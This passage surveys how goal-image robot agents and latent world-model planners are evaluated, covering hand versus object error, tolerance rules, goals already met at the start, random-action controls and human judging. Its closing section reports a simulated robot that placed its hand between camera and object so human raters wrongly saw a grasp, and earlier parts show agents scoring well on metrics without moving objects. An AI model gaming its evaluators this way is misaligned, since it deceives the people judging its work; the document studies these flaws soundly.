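*Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026) compares programs that generate goal images for robots. Like RIG's imagined goals, these images have no p_g from which to compute an object error. The paper instead keeps the robot's policy fixed, changes only the image generator, and measures how often the policy succeeds. In the CALVIN simulator it chains up to five steps together, and in the SIMPLER simulator it runs four tasks with 24 episodes each.

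SIMPLER is also relevant to Pong and colleagues' remark about practicality. According to *Goal Images Are Control Targets*, success rates in SIMPLER correlated strongly with those on physical robots across more than 1,500 paired runs, and SIMPLER ranked the policies correctly on all but one task. A measure available only in simulation may therefore still predict which policy will do better on a physical robot. But this evidence is about success rates, and it doesn't show that a mean error of 3 cm in simulation would also be 3 cm on a real table.

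## Separating hand error from object error

A goal image of a robot at work usually shows a large arm beside a small object. An agent can reproduce most of that image by putting its arm in the right pose, without touching the object.

One reason a VAE can encode the puck less accurately than the arm is that the puck is smaller. If the arm covers 400 pixels of the camera image and the puck covers 10, drawing the arm in entirely the wrong place can make up to 800 pixels wrong, 400 where the arm should be and 400 where it was drawn. The same mistake with the puck makes at most 20 pixels wrong. The KL term penalizes every detail the embedding carries, and this penalty may outweigh the reduction in reconstruction error from correcting so few pixels.

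The arm also moves whenever the agent acts, while the puck moves only when something hits it. Early in training, almost any chance improvement in latent distance therefore comes from the arm. The encoder's training images can have the same bias. When Pong and colleagues collected images by running a random policy in front of a simulated door, most of the images showed the door closed, so an encoder trained on them would gain little from representing the door's angle.

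The size argument also implies exceptions when the object is larger than the hand. In Push-T, the agent's "hand" is a small disk and the object is a large T-shaped block. *LeWAM* (Fu, Siebert and colleagues, 2026) used linear regression on LeWorldModel's embeddings of this task, and recovered the block's state more accurately (R² = 0.95, where 1 is perfect) than the agent's (0.80).

### One rollout through every measure

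Suppose an encoder's embedding has two coordinates, the hand position and 0.1 times the puck position, with both positions in centimetres along a line. The hand starts 20 cm from its position in the goal image and the puck starts 10 cm from its own, so the latent distance is √(20² + 1²), or about 20.0. If the agent moves its hand exactly to the target and never touches the puck, the latent distance falls to 1.0, but the puck is still 10 cm from its goal position.

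A second agent might push the puck exactly into place but stop with its hand 20 cm from the hand's position in the goal image.

| Measure | Start | Only the hand reaches its target | Only the puck reaches its target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Latent distance | 20.0 | 1.0 | 20.0 |
| Mean of hand and puck error | 15 cm | 5 cm | 10 cm |
| Hand error | 20 cm | 0 cm | 20 cm |
| Puck error | 10 cm | 10 cm | 0 cm |
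| Test: puck within 4 cm | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Test: puck within 4 cm and hand within 2 cm | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Test: √(hand error² + puck error²) below 12 cm | Fail | Pass | Fail |
| A person's answer to "Is the puck in place?" | No | No | Yes |

The agent that ignored the puck scores better than the one that moved it on both latent distance and mean error. It also passes the test on the combined distance, which the other agent fails. The mean is a physical measurement, but 20 cm of progress by the hand can make up for no progress by the puck in the average. Nair and colleagues include the arm in RIG's simulated curves, so part of the drop in those curves could come from the arm alone.

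Even an agent that moves the puck exactly to its goal but leaves its hand only 1.5 cm off has a worse latent distance (1.5) than the agent that never touched the puck.

The reward can even discourage pushing. Suppose that the hand is already at its target, and that moving the puck takes a 10-step detour during which the hand is on average 15 cm away. RIG's reward is the negative latent distance at each step, so the detour earns a total of about −150, compared with −10 for staying put over the same 10 steps. In a 50-step episode, at most 40 steps remain in which the reward can be 0 instead of −1. The detour therefore reduces the return by about 140 and later adds at most 40, so a policy that maximises the return leaves the puck where it is.

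### A distance that counts steps

One remedy is to change the distance measure. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* introduces LEXA (Latent Explorer Achiever), an agent with one policy for finding unfamiliar states and another for reaching goal images. The paper trains the goal-reaching policy with either of two rewards.

The first is the cosine similarity between the latent vectors of the current state and the goal. It rises when either the arm or the objects move closer to their positions in the goal, but the arm is under direct control and much easier to match. According to the paper, this produces poor policies that ignore objects.

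The alternative is a temporal distance, an idea that Florensa and colleagues had also used. A network learns to predict how many time steps separate two embeddings. Its training pairs come from rollouts that the goal-reaching policy performs inside the world model. Two states k steps apart get the label k/H, where H is the rollout length. Pairs from different trajectories get the maximum distance, which gives the network examples of distant goals.

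The arm can make a large movement in a few steps, so that movement changes the temporal distance only a little. In the puck example, suppose the quickest route to the goal takes 25 steps, because the arm has to reach the puck, push it and then move to its final pose. Once the hand is in place but the puck is not, the arm still has to go to the puck, push it and come back, which might take 20 steps. The temporal distance has fallen by 20%, while the latent distance has fallen by 95%.

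LEXA's success rates, averaged over the test goals in each environment, were as follows:

| Environment | What the goals involve | Temporal distance | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboKitchen | Objects such as a kettle, a microwave and a light switch | 37.5% | 6.0% |
| RoboBins | An arm, two blocks and two bins | 69.4% | 45.8% |
| Quadruped | Body poses | 31.4% | 56.1% |
| Walker | Body poses | 36.7% | 73.1% |

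The reversal in the last two rows supports the paper's explanation. The quadruped and the walker have no objects to move, so the goal involves only the robot's body, and a distance that depends mostly on the body has an advantage. RoboBins falls in between partly because some of its goals only require the arm to reach a position. There, the two distances differ mainly on goals that involve both blocks.

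A temporal distance isn't enough by itself, though. Dynamic distance learning, an earlier method that also learns one, solved none of the kitchen tasks and 35.4% of those in RoboBins, less than LEXA with cosine distance. The paper attributes this to poor exploration. An agent that rarely moves a block has few examples from which to learn how many steps moving one takes.

### Counting pickups

Pong and colleagues counted pickups during practice and found that only Skew-Fit's rate increased significantly. They attribute this to the choice of practice goals, not to the encoder. Without Skew-Fit's extra weight on rare states, the generated goal images showed the object in the same place on the pickup task, the puck often in its starting position, and the door always closed. An agent can reach goals like these without learning to move anything.

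The experiment supports this diagnosis, since most of the methods compared shared RIG's latent reward but made very different use of the object. However, better goals and a better encoder may both have contributed. Skew-Fit also gives rare images more weight when it trains the VAE, so the encoder is trained more on images of objects that have moved.

A pickup count also leaves out accuracy, because an agent could lift the ball often and always take it to the wrong place. The final distances fill that gap. *Discovering and Achieving Goals via World Models* compares them on Skew-Fit's tasks:

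| Method | Pushing | Pickup |
|---|---|---|
| RIG | 7.7 cm | 3.7 cm |
| Skew-Fit | 4.9 cm | 1.8 cm |
| LEXA with temporal distance | 2.3 cm | 1.4 cm |

RIG's 7.7 cm is only modestly better than the 9.7 cm an idle agent would average if the puck started in the middle of the goal area.

### Passing without touching the object

An agent gets no credit for posing the arm when only object error is measured, but it can pass without going near the object if the object already sits where the goal image shows it.

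In the simulated cube task on which many latent planners are tested, the original test checks only the cube's position. The start and goal come from the same recorded run, 25 steps apart, and in many pairs the cube has barely moved. Fu and colleagues ran an agent that always outputs zero action, and it passed 42.7% of the episodes. Random actions passed 44.0%. Each figure is an average over three seeds of 50 episodes.

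Fu and colleagues then also required the gripper to be within 4 cm of its position in the goal image. The pass rate fell to 2.7% for zero action and 4.7% for random actions.

Hara and Suzuki found the same weakness in a larger sample. Of their 2,000 cube trials, 745 (37%) met the object-only test before the agent acted. They kept the test but also reported the other 1,255 trials separately. LeWorldModel succeeded in 68.5% of all trials but in only 49.7% of those where the cube had to move.

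The two remedies test different abilities. The gripper check turns automatic passes into tests of reaching, whereas excluding those trials leaves only tests of moving the cube. An agent that could position its arm but never grasp anything would still pass many episodes of the corrected test but fail almost all of the 1,255 trials.

Another experiment by Fu and colleagues suggests that such agents exist. When they started each cube episode at the first frame of a recording, LeWorldModel reached 100% of the goals 25 steps away and none of those 50 steps away. The recorded arm may well spend the first 25 steps approaching the cube, in which case the nearer goals require only a reach. Longer plans are also harder to find, so grasping may not explain the whole drop. But LeWAM, their own agent, still reached 88% of the 50-step goals.

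### Should the hand's pose count?

Benchmarks differ in how they treat hand error. The original cube test ignores the gripper, while Push-T's test combines the errors of the disk and the block into one distance. For two other simulated tasks, stacking cubes and putting a pod into a coffee machine, Hara and Suzuki wrote a test with separate limits of 4 cm for the object and 2 cm for the hand.

The argument for leaving out hand error is that people usually care about where the object ends up. Someone who photographs a cup on a shelf to show where it belongs probably doesn't care where the arm was in the photo. If the robot puts the cup there and withdraws its arm, it has done the job, but it would fail a test that also limits hand error.

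Including the hand can also change what the success rate measures. Push-T requires

√(disk error² + block error²) < 20 units,

along with a block angle within 20° of the goal. Hara and Suzuki found that the disk supplied 86% of the squared distance in the median LeWorldModel trial. They then trained a version of the model to encode the disk's position more precisely, and the success rate rose from 91.5% to 93.5%. By a separate test of the block alone, the share of trials with the block in place went from 93.3% to 93.4%. A reader who took Push-T for a test of pushing would credit the new model with an improvement that came almost entirely from the placement of the disk.

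Success on the stacking task is similarly sensitive to the hand limit. Loosening that limit from 2 cm to 4 cm raised LeWorldModel's success rate from 30.1% to 58.7%, and tightening it to 1 cm cut the rate to 0.7%. With the hand limit at 2 cm, tightening the cube limit from 4 cm to 1 cm reduced the rate only to 16.6%.

There are also reasons to count the arm. The goal image is the agent's only instruction, and nothing in it marks the arm as irrelevant. When the goal comes from 25 steps later in a recording, the arm's pose may be the only thing that has changed. For the coffee task, Hara and Suzuki took states from other recordings and checked how many would count as reaching a given goal. The condition on the pod alone accepted 24.6% of them, presumably because the pod ends up in the machine in every recording. Adding the hand condition reduced this to 4.7%. The hand can also be part of the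 outcome, since a cube resting on a stack and a cube still in the gripper are different results even if the cube is in the same place.

Whether to include the hand depends on the claim. A paper that says its agent reaches the state in the goal image has to check the hand, because the hand is part of that state. If the claim is only that the agent can rearrange objects, the paper needs evidence that the objects moved, which a correct hand pose doesn't provide. Push-T's combined distance suits neither claim well, because a good hand position allows more error in the block, a problem that separate limits for the hand and the block avoid.

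Even with separate limits on hand and object error, most successes can come from trials where the agent only has to move its hand. Hara and Suzuki built a planner modelled on DINO-WM, using the small version of DINOv2. It succeeded in 32.0% of 1,000 stacking trials. In 474 of those trials, the cubes started within tolerance of their goal positions, so the agent only had to place its hand, and it succeeded in 61.2% of them. In the other 526, it had to move a cube, and it succeeded in 5.7%. About 290 of the 320 successes therefore didn't require moving a cube.

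### How precisely encoders locate the hand

If a test requires the hand to be within 2 cm of its goal, latent distance has to distinguish a hand inside the limit from one just outside it. Hara and Suzuki tested whether embeddings contain the hand's position at that precision. They fitted a linear regression from the embedding to the true hand position, then measured its error on held-out images.

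On the stacking task, the median error exceeded 2 cm for all four models they examined: 3.2 cm for LeWorldModel, 3.10 cm and 2.10 cm for the small and large versions of DINOv2, and 4.02 cm for V-JEPA 2, a network pretrained on video. They chose linear regression because the planning cost is a Euclidean distance, and they argue that a difference in hand position has to be linearly readable to affect that distance.

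The comparison depends on the 2 cm limit that Hara and Suzuki set. With a 4 cm limit, three of the four models would have been precise enough, and V-JEPA 2 would have missed it by less than a millimetre. They chose the stricter limit because 5.4% of stacking trials passed at the start with a 4 cm limit, compared with 1.7% at 2 cm. They set it before testing their new training method.

A bigger qualification is that the planner scores predicted embeddings at the end of a plan, not those images. For LeWorldModel, the median hand error in those embeddings was 1.47 cm, with 26% of cases beyond 2 cm. The regression also measures absolute position across the whole workspace, so it could place two nearby hand positions 3 cm too far to the left and still separate them correctly. The finding shows that these encoders represent the hand coarsely, but it doesn't prove that the planner can't distinguish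 a good final pose from a bad one.

The result is compatible with the worked example, where the embedding follows the hand exactly and hardly responds to the puck. How much a quantity affects the distance is separate from how precisely the embedding records it. An encoder can respond strongly to a 20 cm hand error and still barely distinguish a 1 cm error from a 3 cm one. Precise information about an object also does not ensure that the agent moves it. LeWorldModel's embeddings gave the position of the carried cube to within 1.82 cm and that of the base cube to within 0.96 cm, but the planner succeeded in only 16.1% of the trials where it had to move a cube.

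Hara and Suzuki tried to correct the imprecision during training. They added a linear layer that predicts the true hand position from the embedding, included its error in the training loss, and discarded the layer afterwards. This cut LeWorldModel's median hand readout error from 3.15 cm to 0.14 cm. But the readout error for the base cube, which the hand never touches, rose from 0.96 cm to 3.49 cm.

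The agent's behaviour changed in the same direction. Among the trials that required moving a cube, the original and the retrained model both failed in 794. In those failures, their median final errors were:

| Model | Hand error | Object error |
|---|---|---|
| Original LeWorldModel | 5.07 cm | 9.83 cm |
| Trained to encode the hand | 3.19 cm | 11.07 cm |

Averaging the two columns would give 7.45 cm for the original and 7.13 cm for the retrained model, a slight improvement, even though the cubes ended farther from their goals. The overall success rate did not show the change clearly either. A gain of 5.9 percentage points in trials that needed only a reach partly offset a loss of 8.2 points in trials where a cube had to move, leaving an overall drop of 1.3 points that was not statistically significant.

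Training the embedding to encode both the hand and the cubes avoided that loss and raised overall success by 5.05 points. Most of the gain again came from reaching. Success rose by 9.1 points in the reach-only trials and by a statistically insignificant 1.2 points in the others. On the frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, the hand readout error from predicted embeddings fell from 1.18 cm to 0.58 cm, but the success rate also fell, from 29.5% to 24.4%.

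## Success rates: thresholds, goal selection and step budgets

The simplest success test compares a single distance d with a tolerance ε. Under one common rule, an episode with a step budget of B passes if

d(s_t, g) < ε at any step t ≤ B.

A stricter rule requires the final state to satisfy d(s_B, g) < ε. The evaluation's designer has to decide which quantities d covers, how large ε is, which rule applies, where the goals come from and how many steps the agent gets. Some of these decisions can change the same agent's success rate by tens of percentage points.

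### The tests in use

Researchers test many latent planners on the four simulated tasks that Maes and colleagues used for LeWorldModel. Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Motion-Guided Contrastive Regularization for Latent World Models*, spell out the tests:

| Task | What the agent controls | An episode passes when |
|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | A point that moves between two rooms through a door | The point is less than 16 units from its goal, in a frame 224 units wide |
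| Reacher | An arm with two joints | Each joint is within 0.05 radians (about 3°) of its goal angle |
| Push-T | A disk that pushes a T-shaped block | The combined position error of disk and block is below 20 units, in a frame 512 units wide, and the block's angle is within π/9 (20°) |
| Cube | A robot arm that moves a cube | The cube's centre is within 0.04 m of its goal position |

The Cube test ignores orientation, so a cube turned by 45° can still pass. Chen and colleagues apply this test to OGBench's single-cube task, and so does *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold* (You, Tao and colleagues, 2026).

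On Reacher, a success test that subtracts raw joint angles can fail an agent whose view matches the goal image exactly. The shoulder joint can turn without limit, so two shoulder angles a full turn apart produce the same picture but differ by 2π, or about 6.28 radians. You et al. avoid this by comparing the angles on a circle. They also start each episode at rest, because a single image can't show the planner how fast the arm is moving.

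The original LeWorldModel evaluation does neither. When You and colleagues tested a LeWorldModel they had trained themselves, it succeeded in 99.6% of Reacher episodes under their own protocol and 86.0% under the original one. The start and goal pairs also differed, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gap comes from the angles or the velocities.

For scenes with several objects, Chen and colleagues require the largest position error among the task's movable objects to be at most 5 cm. A well-placed object therefore can't make up for a badly placed one, unlike in Push-T, where a good disk position can.

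### Passing through a goal

You and colleagues use the any-step rule, as OGBench does, so their agents only have to pass through the goal.

In TwoRoom, an agent succeeds if it is within 16 units of the goal at any step. An agent that moves 4 units per step in a straight line through the goal and on to a wall 100 units beyond it would spend about eight steps within that distance, so it would succeed. An agent that stops 17 units short of the goal would fail, even though it ends much closer. If only the last step counted, both would fail.

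The task determines whether an agent can succeed by passing through the goal state or must stay there. A delivery robot has to stop at the right door, and an arm placing a cube has to leave it at the goal position. But some goal images show a state that no agent could hold, such as an arm in mid-swing. Requiring the agent to stay there would add a condition that isn't in the image.

An agent can also pass by luck under the any-step rule, and the chance of this grows with the step budget. If a random agent had an independent 1% chance of being inside the tolerance at each step, it would pass 39% of episodes with 50 steps and 78% with 150. Under the last-step rule, it would pass 1% in both cases. Real positions depend on the ones before them, so the increase would be smaller. But extra steps can never turn a pass into a failure under the any-step rule.

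If evaluators let each episode continue after the first success, they can easily report both how often the agent reaches the goal at any point and how often it is there at the end. The difference is the share of episodes in which the agent reached the goal but had left it by the end.

### Goal offset and step budget

Evaluators often take the start and the goal from the same recorded run, with the goal a fixed number of steps after the start. This goal offset doesn't reliably indicate distance, because an agent can travel far in 25 steps or end up almost where it began. You et al. therefore regrouped their test pairs by the physical distance between start and goal. With the usual latent cost, LeWorldModel's success rate on TwoRoom fell from 99.8% for the nearest fifth to 7.6% for the farthest fifth.

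The step budget also matters. Du and colleagues test each planner at four combinations of goal offset and step budget, labelled from "easy" to "extreme". On Reacher, LeWorldModel succeeded in 40% of the "easy" episodes, where the goal was 10 steps ahead and the budget was 25 steps. It succeeded in 96% of the "hard" episodes, where the goal was 50 steps ahead and the budget was 100. The agent had 50 spare steps in the hard episodes, compared with 15 in the easy ones, and this may have mattered more than the longer offset.

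*Rethinking Actions* (Yang, Ai and colleagues, 2026) instead keeps the budget at 50 steps while the offset grows from 30 to 50. Its planner's success rate on Push-T falls from 94.35% to 56.90%. The goals are farther ahead, but the number of spare steps also falls from 20 to zero. At an offset of 50, an agent that needs 55 steps to reach a goal the demonstrator reached in 50 counts as a failure. The paper also determines which episodes are eligible separately for each offset, so the two rates may not come from the same episodes.

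You and colleagues set the budget to twice the offset, which keeps the ratio constant. LeWorldModel's success on Push-T still falls from 90.6% at offset 25 to 43.3% at offset 50. Less spare time therefore isn't the only reason that success falls with longer offsets, although Yang and colleagues tested a different planner.

### The LeWorldModel reproduction on TwoRoom

Maes and colleagues report that LeWorldModel reaches about 87% of goals on TwoRoom, while the comparison methods reach 97–100%. The lower score is surprising because TwoRoom is the simplest of the four tasks. Singh (2026), in *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result*, tried to reproduce the 87% using both a rebuilt, retrained model and the weights that Maes and colleagues had released. Testing the released weights makes it possible to change the evaluation while keeping the model the same.

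The paper's appendix specifies goals 100 frames ahead and a budget of 150 steps, but the configuration file in the released code specifies 25 frames and 50 steps. Singh ran both evaluations and several variants, each on 50 episodes.

| Goal | Step budget | Released weights | Random actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 frames ahead | 50 | 42 of 50 (84.0%) | 9 of 50 (18.0%) |
| 100 frames ahead | 50 | 6 of 50 (12.0%) | 0 of 50 |
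| 100 frames ahead | 150 | 7 of 50 (14.0%) | 1 of 50 (2.0%) |
| The episode's recorded target | 150 | 4 of 50 (8.0%) | – |

Only the configuration file's settings give a result close to the published 87%. They give 84.0%, with a 95% confidence interval of 71.5% to 91.7%, which includes the published figure.

The first and last rows use the same 50 episodes but different goals. The goal in the first row is the position the data-collecting agent had reached after 25 frames, and the goal in the last row is the target that agent was trying to reach. The released weights solved 39 episodes only with the first row's goal and one episode only with the last row's. The targets were farther from the start, at about 136 units on average compared with 46 for the 25-frame positions, and tripling the step budget didn't make up for the extra distance.

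The success rate also doesn't show how far from the goal the failed episodes ended. With goals 25 frames ahead, 42 of the 50 episodes came within 16 units of the goal, but the mean distance fell only from 46 to 25 units. If the successful episodes stopped when they succeeded, the other eight must have ended at least 70 units away on average. A slightly looser tolerance would not have turned these failures into successes.

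#### Why the 100-frame goals are unusual

The recorded episodes last at most 101 frames, so a goal exactly 100 frames after the starting frame can only come from a full-length episode, with the first frame as the start and the last as the goal. Of the 10,000 episodes, 6,056 are full-length. In these episodes the data-collecting agent ran out of time, and it had reached its target in only 91 of them. Almost all of the goals are therefore places where an unsuccessful agent happened to be when time ran out.

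Singh attributes the low scores at this offset to the dataset rather than the planner. The dataset determines which goals appear, but Singh's other results suggest that the planner matters too. One of Singh's models, trained before several corrections to the data processing, reached 80.0% of the same 100-frame goals within 150 steps, while the released weights reached 14.0%.

The choice of offset even changes which model looks best:

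| Model | 25 frames, 50 steps | 100 frames, 50 steps | 100 frames, 150 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singh's earlier model | 78.0% | 54.0% | 80.0% |
| Released weights | 84.0% | 12.0% | 14.0% |
| Singh's corrected model | 94.0% | 20.0% | 26.0% |

The earlier model ranks last on the nearer goals and first on the farther ones. It also gains 26 points from the longer budget, while the released weights gain two. According to Singh, extra steps help a planner that was running out of them but do little for one heading the wrong way.

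#### How far the reproduction can be trusted

Singh worked alone, tested one environment and trained each model with a single random seed. With 50 episodes per condition, small differences are uncertain. The corrected model's lead of 94.0% to 84.0% is a difference of five episodes, and Singh does not treat it as established (p = 0.0625). Maes and colleagues did not publish which episodes they used, so Singh drew a new set. Singh also took "100 frames ahead" to mean exactly 100. The documentation of the related evaluation software describes the offset as a maximum, which would make all 10,000 episodes eligible, but Singh did not test that reading.

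Singh wrote to the corresponding author on 31 July 2026 to ask which settings had produced the published figure, and had received no reply by the time of submission.

You and colleagues ran the same released weights under the original protocol with goals 25 steps ahead and got 85.3% over 150 episodes. In their own protocol, where the start and goal are always in different rooms, success was also 85.3% at offset 25, but fell to 61.9% at offset 50 and 28.0% at offset 75. The decline with distance therefore doesn't depend on Singh's code or on the 101-frame limit. When You and colleagues replaced the planner's latent cost with one based on paths through the training data, the same weights reached 95.1% of the goals at offset 75, so nearly all of those goals were reachable.

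### Goals already satisfied at the start

If a start state already meets the test, the any-step rule gives the agent a pass whatever it does next. It could knock the cube off the table and still succeed. Papers from 2026 treat these cases differently:

| Paper | Goals already satisfied at the start |
|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, on Cube | Count as successes, following the original LeWorldModel code |
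| Chen and colleagues, on LIBERO-Object | Discard and draw again |
| You and colleagues, on all four tasks | Discard before drawing the test pairs |
| Hara and Suzuki, on Cube | Count, but also report the remaining trials separately |

You et al. credit their rule to Sun, Zhao and Zhang's *INTACT* (2026). They also take from it the estimate that 38% of randomly sampled Cube pairs are satisfied at the start, which is close to the 37% that Hara and Suzuki found.

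The effect on a success rate is easy to calculate. If a fraction f of the pairs pass automatically and the agent succeeds in a fraction m of the others, the reported rate is

f + (1 − f) · m.

With goals 25 steps ahead, You and colleagues found that LeWorldModel's released weights succeeded in 44.7% of Cube episodes once they had removed the satisfied pairs. For m = 0.447 and f = 0.38, the formula predicts a rate of about 66% when those pairs are included. They measured 69.3% under the original protocol. Automatic passes alone could account for nearly all of the difference between 44.7% and 69.3%, although other settings also changed and the three runs behind the 69.3% had a standard deviation of 12.1 points.

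Automatic passes also shrink the differences between agents, because every agent gets them. If 38% of pairs pass automatically, a true gap of 10 points becomes 6.2. The new cost from You et al. raised success on Cube by 11.2 points without the satisfied pairs, which implies a gain of 6.9 points with them. The measured gain was 6.0 points, with a confidence interval that included zero, so counting satisfied pairs can hide a real improvement as well as make a weak agent look competent.

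The main argument for counting episodes that start with the goal already met is comparability, since a paper that excludes them can't compare its success rates directly with earlier results. Another reason to include them is to test whether an agent leaves a finished scene alone, but this only works if success is judged on the final state. If meeting the goal at any step counts as success, the agent passes before it can disturb anything.

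Discarding these pairs also creates a problem, because the remaining set depends on the tolerance. With a looser tolerance, more pairs count as satisfied and are removed, so changing the tolerance alters both how hard the test is and which goals it includes. Reporting the success rate with and without the satisfied pairs avoids most of these problems and requires no extra runs.

Success rates from different tasks are hard to compare, even within a paper, when the tasks differ in how they treat pairs that are already satisfied at the start. Chen and colleagues report that LeWorldModel succeeds in 74% of Cube episodes and 14% of LIBERO-Object episodes. If 38% of their Cube pairs were also satisfied at the start, LeWorldModel solved about 58% of the rest. LIBERO-Object would still be much harder, but the gap would be 44 points instead of 60.

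### No-action and random-action controls

Controls measure how often an agent can pass an evaluation without pursuing the goal. A no-action agent passes when the goal is already satisfied or when the scene moves into place by itself, as a Reacher arm might if it starts with some speed. A random-action agent can also reach goals close to the start by chance. Fu and colleagues found that both agents can pass more than 40% of episodes on Cube.

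Discarding goals that are already satisfied at the start makes the no-action control less informative, because an agent that does nothing in a motionless scene then always fails. The random-action control is still useful because a goal just outside the tolerance takes very little skill to reach.

Du and colleagues' main comparison includes an agent that takes random actions. Each cell below gives LeWorldModel's success rate, then the random agent's, over the same 50 episodes.

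| Task | 10 steps ahead, budget 25 | 25 ahead, budget 50 | 50 ahead, budget 100 | 75 ahead, budget 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TwoRoom | 96% / 66% | 88% / 24% | 62% / 8% | 50% / 2% |
| Reacher | 40% / 12% | 76% / 10% | 96% / 6% | 84% / 6% |
| Push-T | 78% / 14% | 88% / 2% | 58% / 2% | 12% / 0% |
| Cube | 98% / 68% | 82% / 44% | 56% / 26% | 70% / 40% |

With the settings from LeWorldModel's configuration file (second column), the planner's success rates on TwoRoom, Push-T and Cube are all between 82% and 88%, while the random agent's are 24%, 2% and 44%, respectively. An 82% on Cube is therefore much weaker evidence of skill than an 88% on Push-T.

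The control also helps explain an odd result in the bottom row. LeWorldModel scores 14 points higher on Cube with goals 75 steps ahead than with goals 50 steps ahead, although the step budget is the same. The random agent improves by the same amount, which suggests the more distant set contained more easy goals. Without the control, a reader might have concluded that LeWorldModel plans better over long periods.

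Subtracting the random agent's success rate from the planner's gives only a rough measure of skill. If the planner passes every episode that the random agent passes, the difference is the share of episodes that took skill, but the random agent may get lucky on some that the planner fails. Running both agents on the same start-goal pairs and publishing the result for each episode would show how many episodes both pass.

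A paper that reports a random agent's success rate should also say how it samples the actions and how long it holds each one. Suppose one random agent picks a new direction at every step, and another holds each direction for five steps. In open space, the second typically ends up √5, or about 2.2, times as far from where it started, so the two could have quite different success rates on the same goals.

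A planner score below the random agent's is usually worth investigating before blaming the model. Singh initially tested three trained models in a simplified, 32-pixel copy of TwoRoom, and all three did worse than random actions. The copy looked almost the same as the original to a person, but its images were far from anything in the encoder's training data, so the results did not measure how well the models planned.

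Controls can't catch every mistake. In an early test of the released weights, Singh gave the model actions on the wrong scale, and it reached 46.0% of the goals instead of 84.0%. The random agent's score was unaffected because that agent doesn't use the model, and 46.0% was still comfortably above that score. Singh found the error by looking at the 27 individual failures, 22 of which had ended farther from the goal than they began.

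## Success judged by people

When a physical robot setup has no instruments to track the objects, a person often has to look at the scene and decide whether the agent reached the goal shown in the image. Nair and colleagues avoided this in RIG's real-robot puck experiment by measuring the puck's distance from the goal by hand. Readers can compare that distance with any tolerance they choose, whereas a yes-or-no verdict depends on the judge's own tolerance.

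People also judge outcomes that are hard to define by coordinates. *PROVE* (Lyu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) collected human verdicts on 6,500 attempts at 65 household actions in RoboCasa365, a kitchen simulator with built-in success tests. The robot followed written instructions instead of goal images, but the simulator's tests have the same weakness as any test on coordinates. They passed an attempt that left a mug close enough to the coffee dispenser but on its side, and another that left a blender lid touching the blender without covering the opening. Their results matched the human verdicts on only 69.09% of the attempts.

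The size and direction of the error also depend on the robot's policy. For the policy behind those 6,500 attempts, about 46% of attempts passed the built-in tests, while people judged 58% successful. For four other policies, the tests gave success rates 12 to 40 percentage points higher than an automatic judge that Lyu and colleagues developed. When the two disagreed, human reviewers who didn't know which verdict came from which method agreed with the judge 95.42% of the time. So no fixed correction would convert the simulator's success rates into human ones.

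### The Skew-Fit door

Pong and colleagues trained two agents to open a real door, one with RIG and one with Skew-Fit. They couldn't easily measure the door's angle, so they judged success by eye. After every seven and a half minutes of interaction, they tested the agent on five goals and checked whether the last state of each attempt reached the target angle. They plotted the cumulative number of successes. Skew-Fit opened the door occasionally after three hours and almost always after five and a half, while RIG started to open it only after five hours. The paper's conclusion reports a 95% success rate for Skew-Fit.

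Errors of judgement probably don't explain the two-hour difference, because anyone can tell an open door from a shut one. The 95% is harder to interpret. The main text doesn't report how many people judged the attempts, whether they knew which agent they were watching, how far the door could be from the target angle and still count as a success, or how many attempts the figure covers. A single round of five goals can't produce 95%, so the figure must combine at least four rounds (19 successes in 20 attempts).

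On a cumulative plot, the success rate is the slope of the curve, not its height. An agent that solved one goal in each of 40 rounds has the same total, 40 successes, as an agent that solved nothing for 32 rounds and then all five goals in each of the last eight. If an agent forgot how to open the door, its curve would stop rising but never fall.

### What a handful of trials can show

Suppose an agent has a true success rate p and succeeds in a share p̂ of n independent trials. The 95% Wilson interval contains every value of p that satisfies

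|p̂ − p| ≤ 1.96 · √(p(1 − p)/n).

If all n trials succeed, p̂ is 1. At the lower end of the interval the two sides are equal, and squaring them gives (1 − p)² = 3.84 · p(1 − p)/n. Dividing by 1 − p and solving for p leaves

p = n / (n + 3.84).

| Result | Lower bound on the true success rate |
|---|---|
| 5 of 5 | 57% |
| 10 of 10 | 72% |
| 15 of 15 | 80% |
| 50 of 50 | 93% |

One perfect round of five is even weaker evidence when it comes from a long series. Five and a half hours of the door experiment contain 44 rounds, and an agent that solved half of its goals throughout would have about a 75% chance of at least one perfect round. For 19 successes in 20 attempts, the confidence interval for the success rate runs from 76% to 99%.

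*V-JEPA 2* (2025) tests V-JEPA 2-AC, a latent planner, on robot arms in two labs, with 10 trials per task in each lab. The object's location and the arm's starting pose vary between trials. For reaching, the paper reports hand error, which fell below 4 cm on all three goals it plots. For tasks with objects, it reports the share of successful trials. The section with these results doesn't identify who judged success or the rule they used.

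The planner picked up a cup and put it in place in 16 of 20 trials. Octo, a policy that imitates recorded actions, did so in 3 of 20. The intervals for these success rates are 58% to 92% and 5% to 36%, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. When the task was to move a box that the arm was holding, the planner succeeded 15 times and Octo 14 times, a difference too small to rank them.

These intervals assume that conditions stay the same. *Robot Learning as an Empirical Science* (Kress-Gazit, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2024) describes a shirt-folding policy that succeeded in 13 of 20 runs from four starting arrangements, a result whose interval goes no lower than 43%. After the lab was reorganised, the policy failed all eight runs from the same arrangements.

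### When the judge sees only what the camera sees

A person judging success may see the same camera images as the agent, but doesn't rely on its encoder. They can therefore notice visible details that the encoder has discarded, such as a puck that never moved, but can't see anything the camera didn't capture.

If a cup and a gripper are on the same line of sight, 80 cm and 70 cm from the camera respectively, the gripper's fingers seem to be around the cup in the picture despite the 10 cm gap. The gripper looks about 14% larger than it would in a real grasp. In one of Skew-Fit's 48-pixel images, it might be eight pixels wide instead of seven.

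An agent trained on human judgments has exploited this kind of gap. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues showed people pairs of short clips and asked which was better. They fitted a reward function to these choices and trained the agent on it. OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes a simulated robot that was supposed to grasp objects but instead placed its hand between the camera and the object, so that it only appeared to be grasping. The researchers fixed this particular problem by adding thick white lines to the scene to help the evaluators judge depth.

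An image-goal agent could end up with its hand in front of the object instead of grasping it, even without human feedback. If the goal image shows a grasp, this pose produces a similar picture and probably a small latent distance. A person who grades the agent from its own camera could then also wrongly count the attempt as a success.

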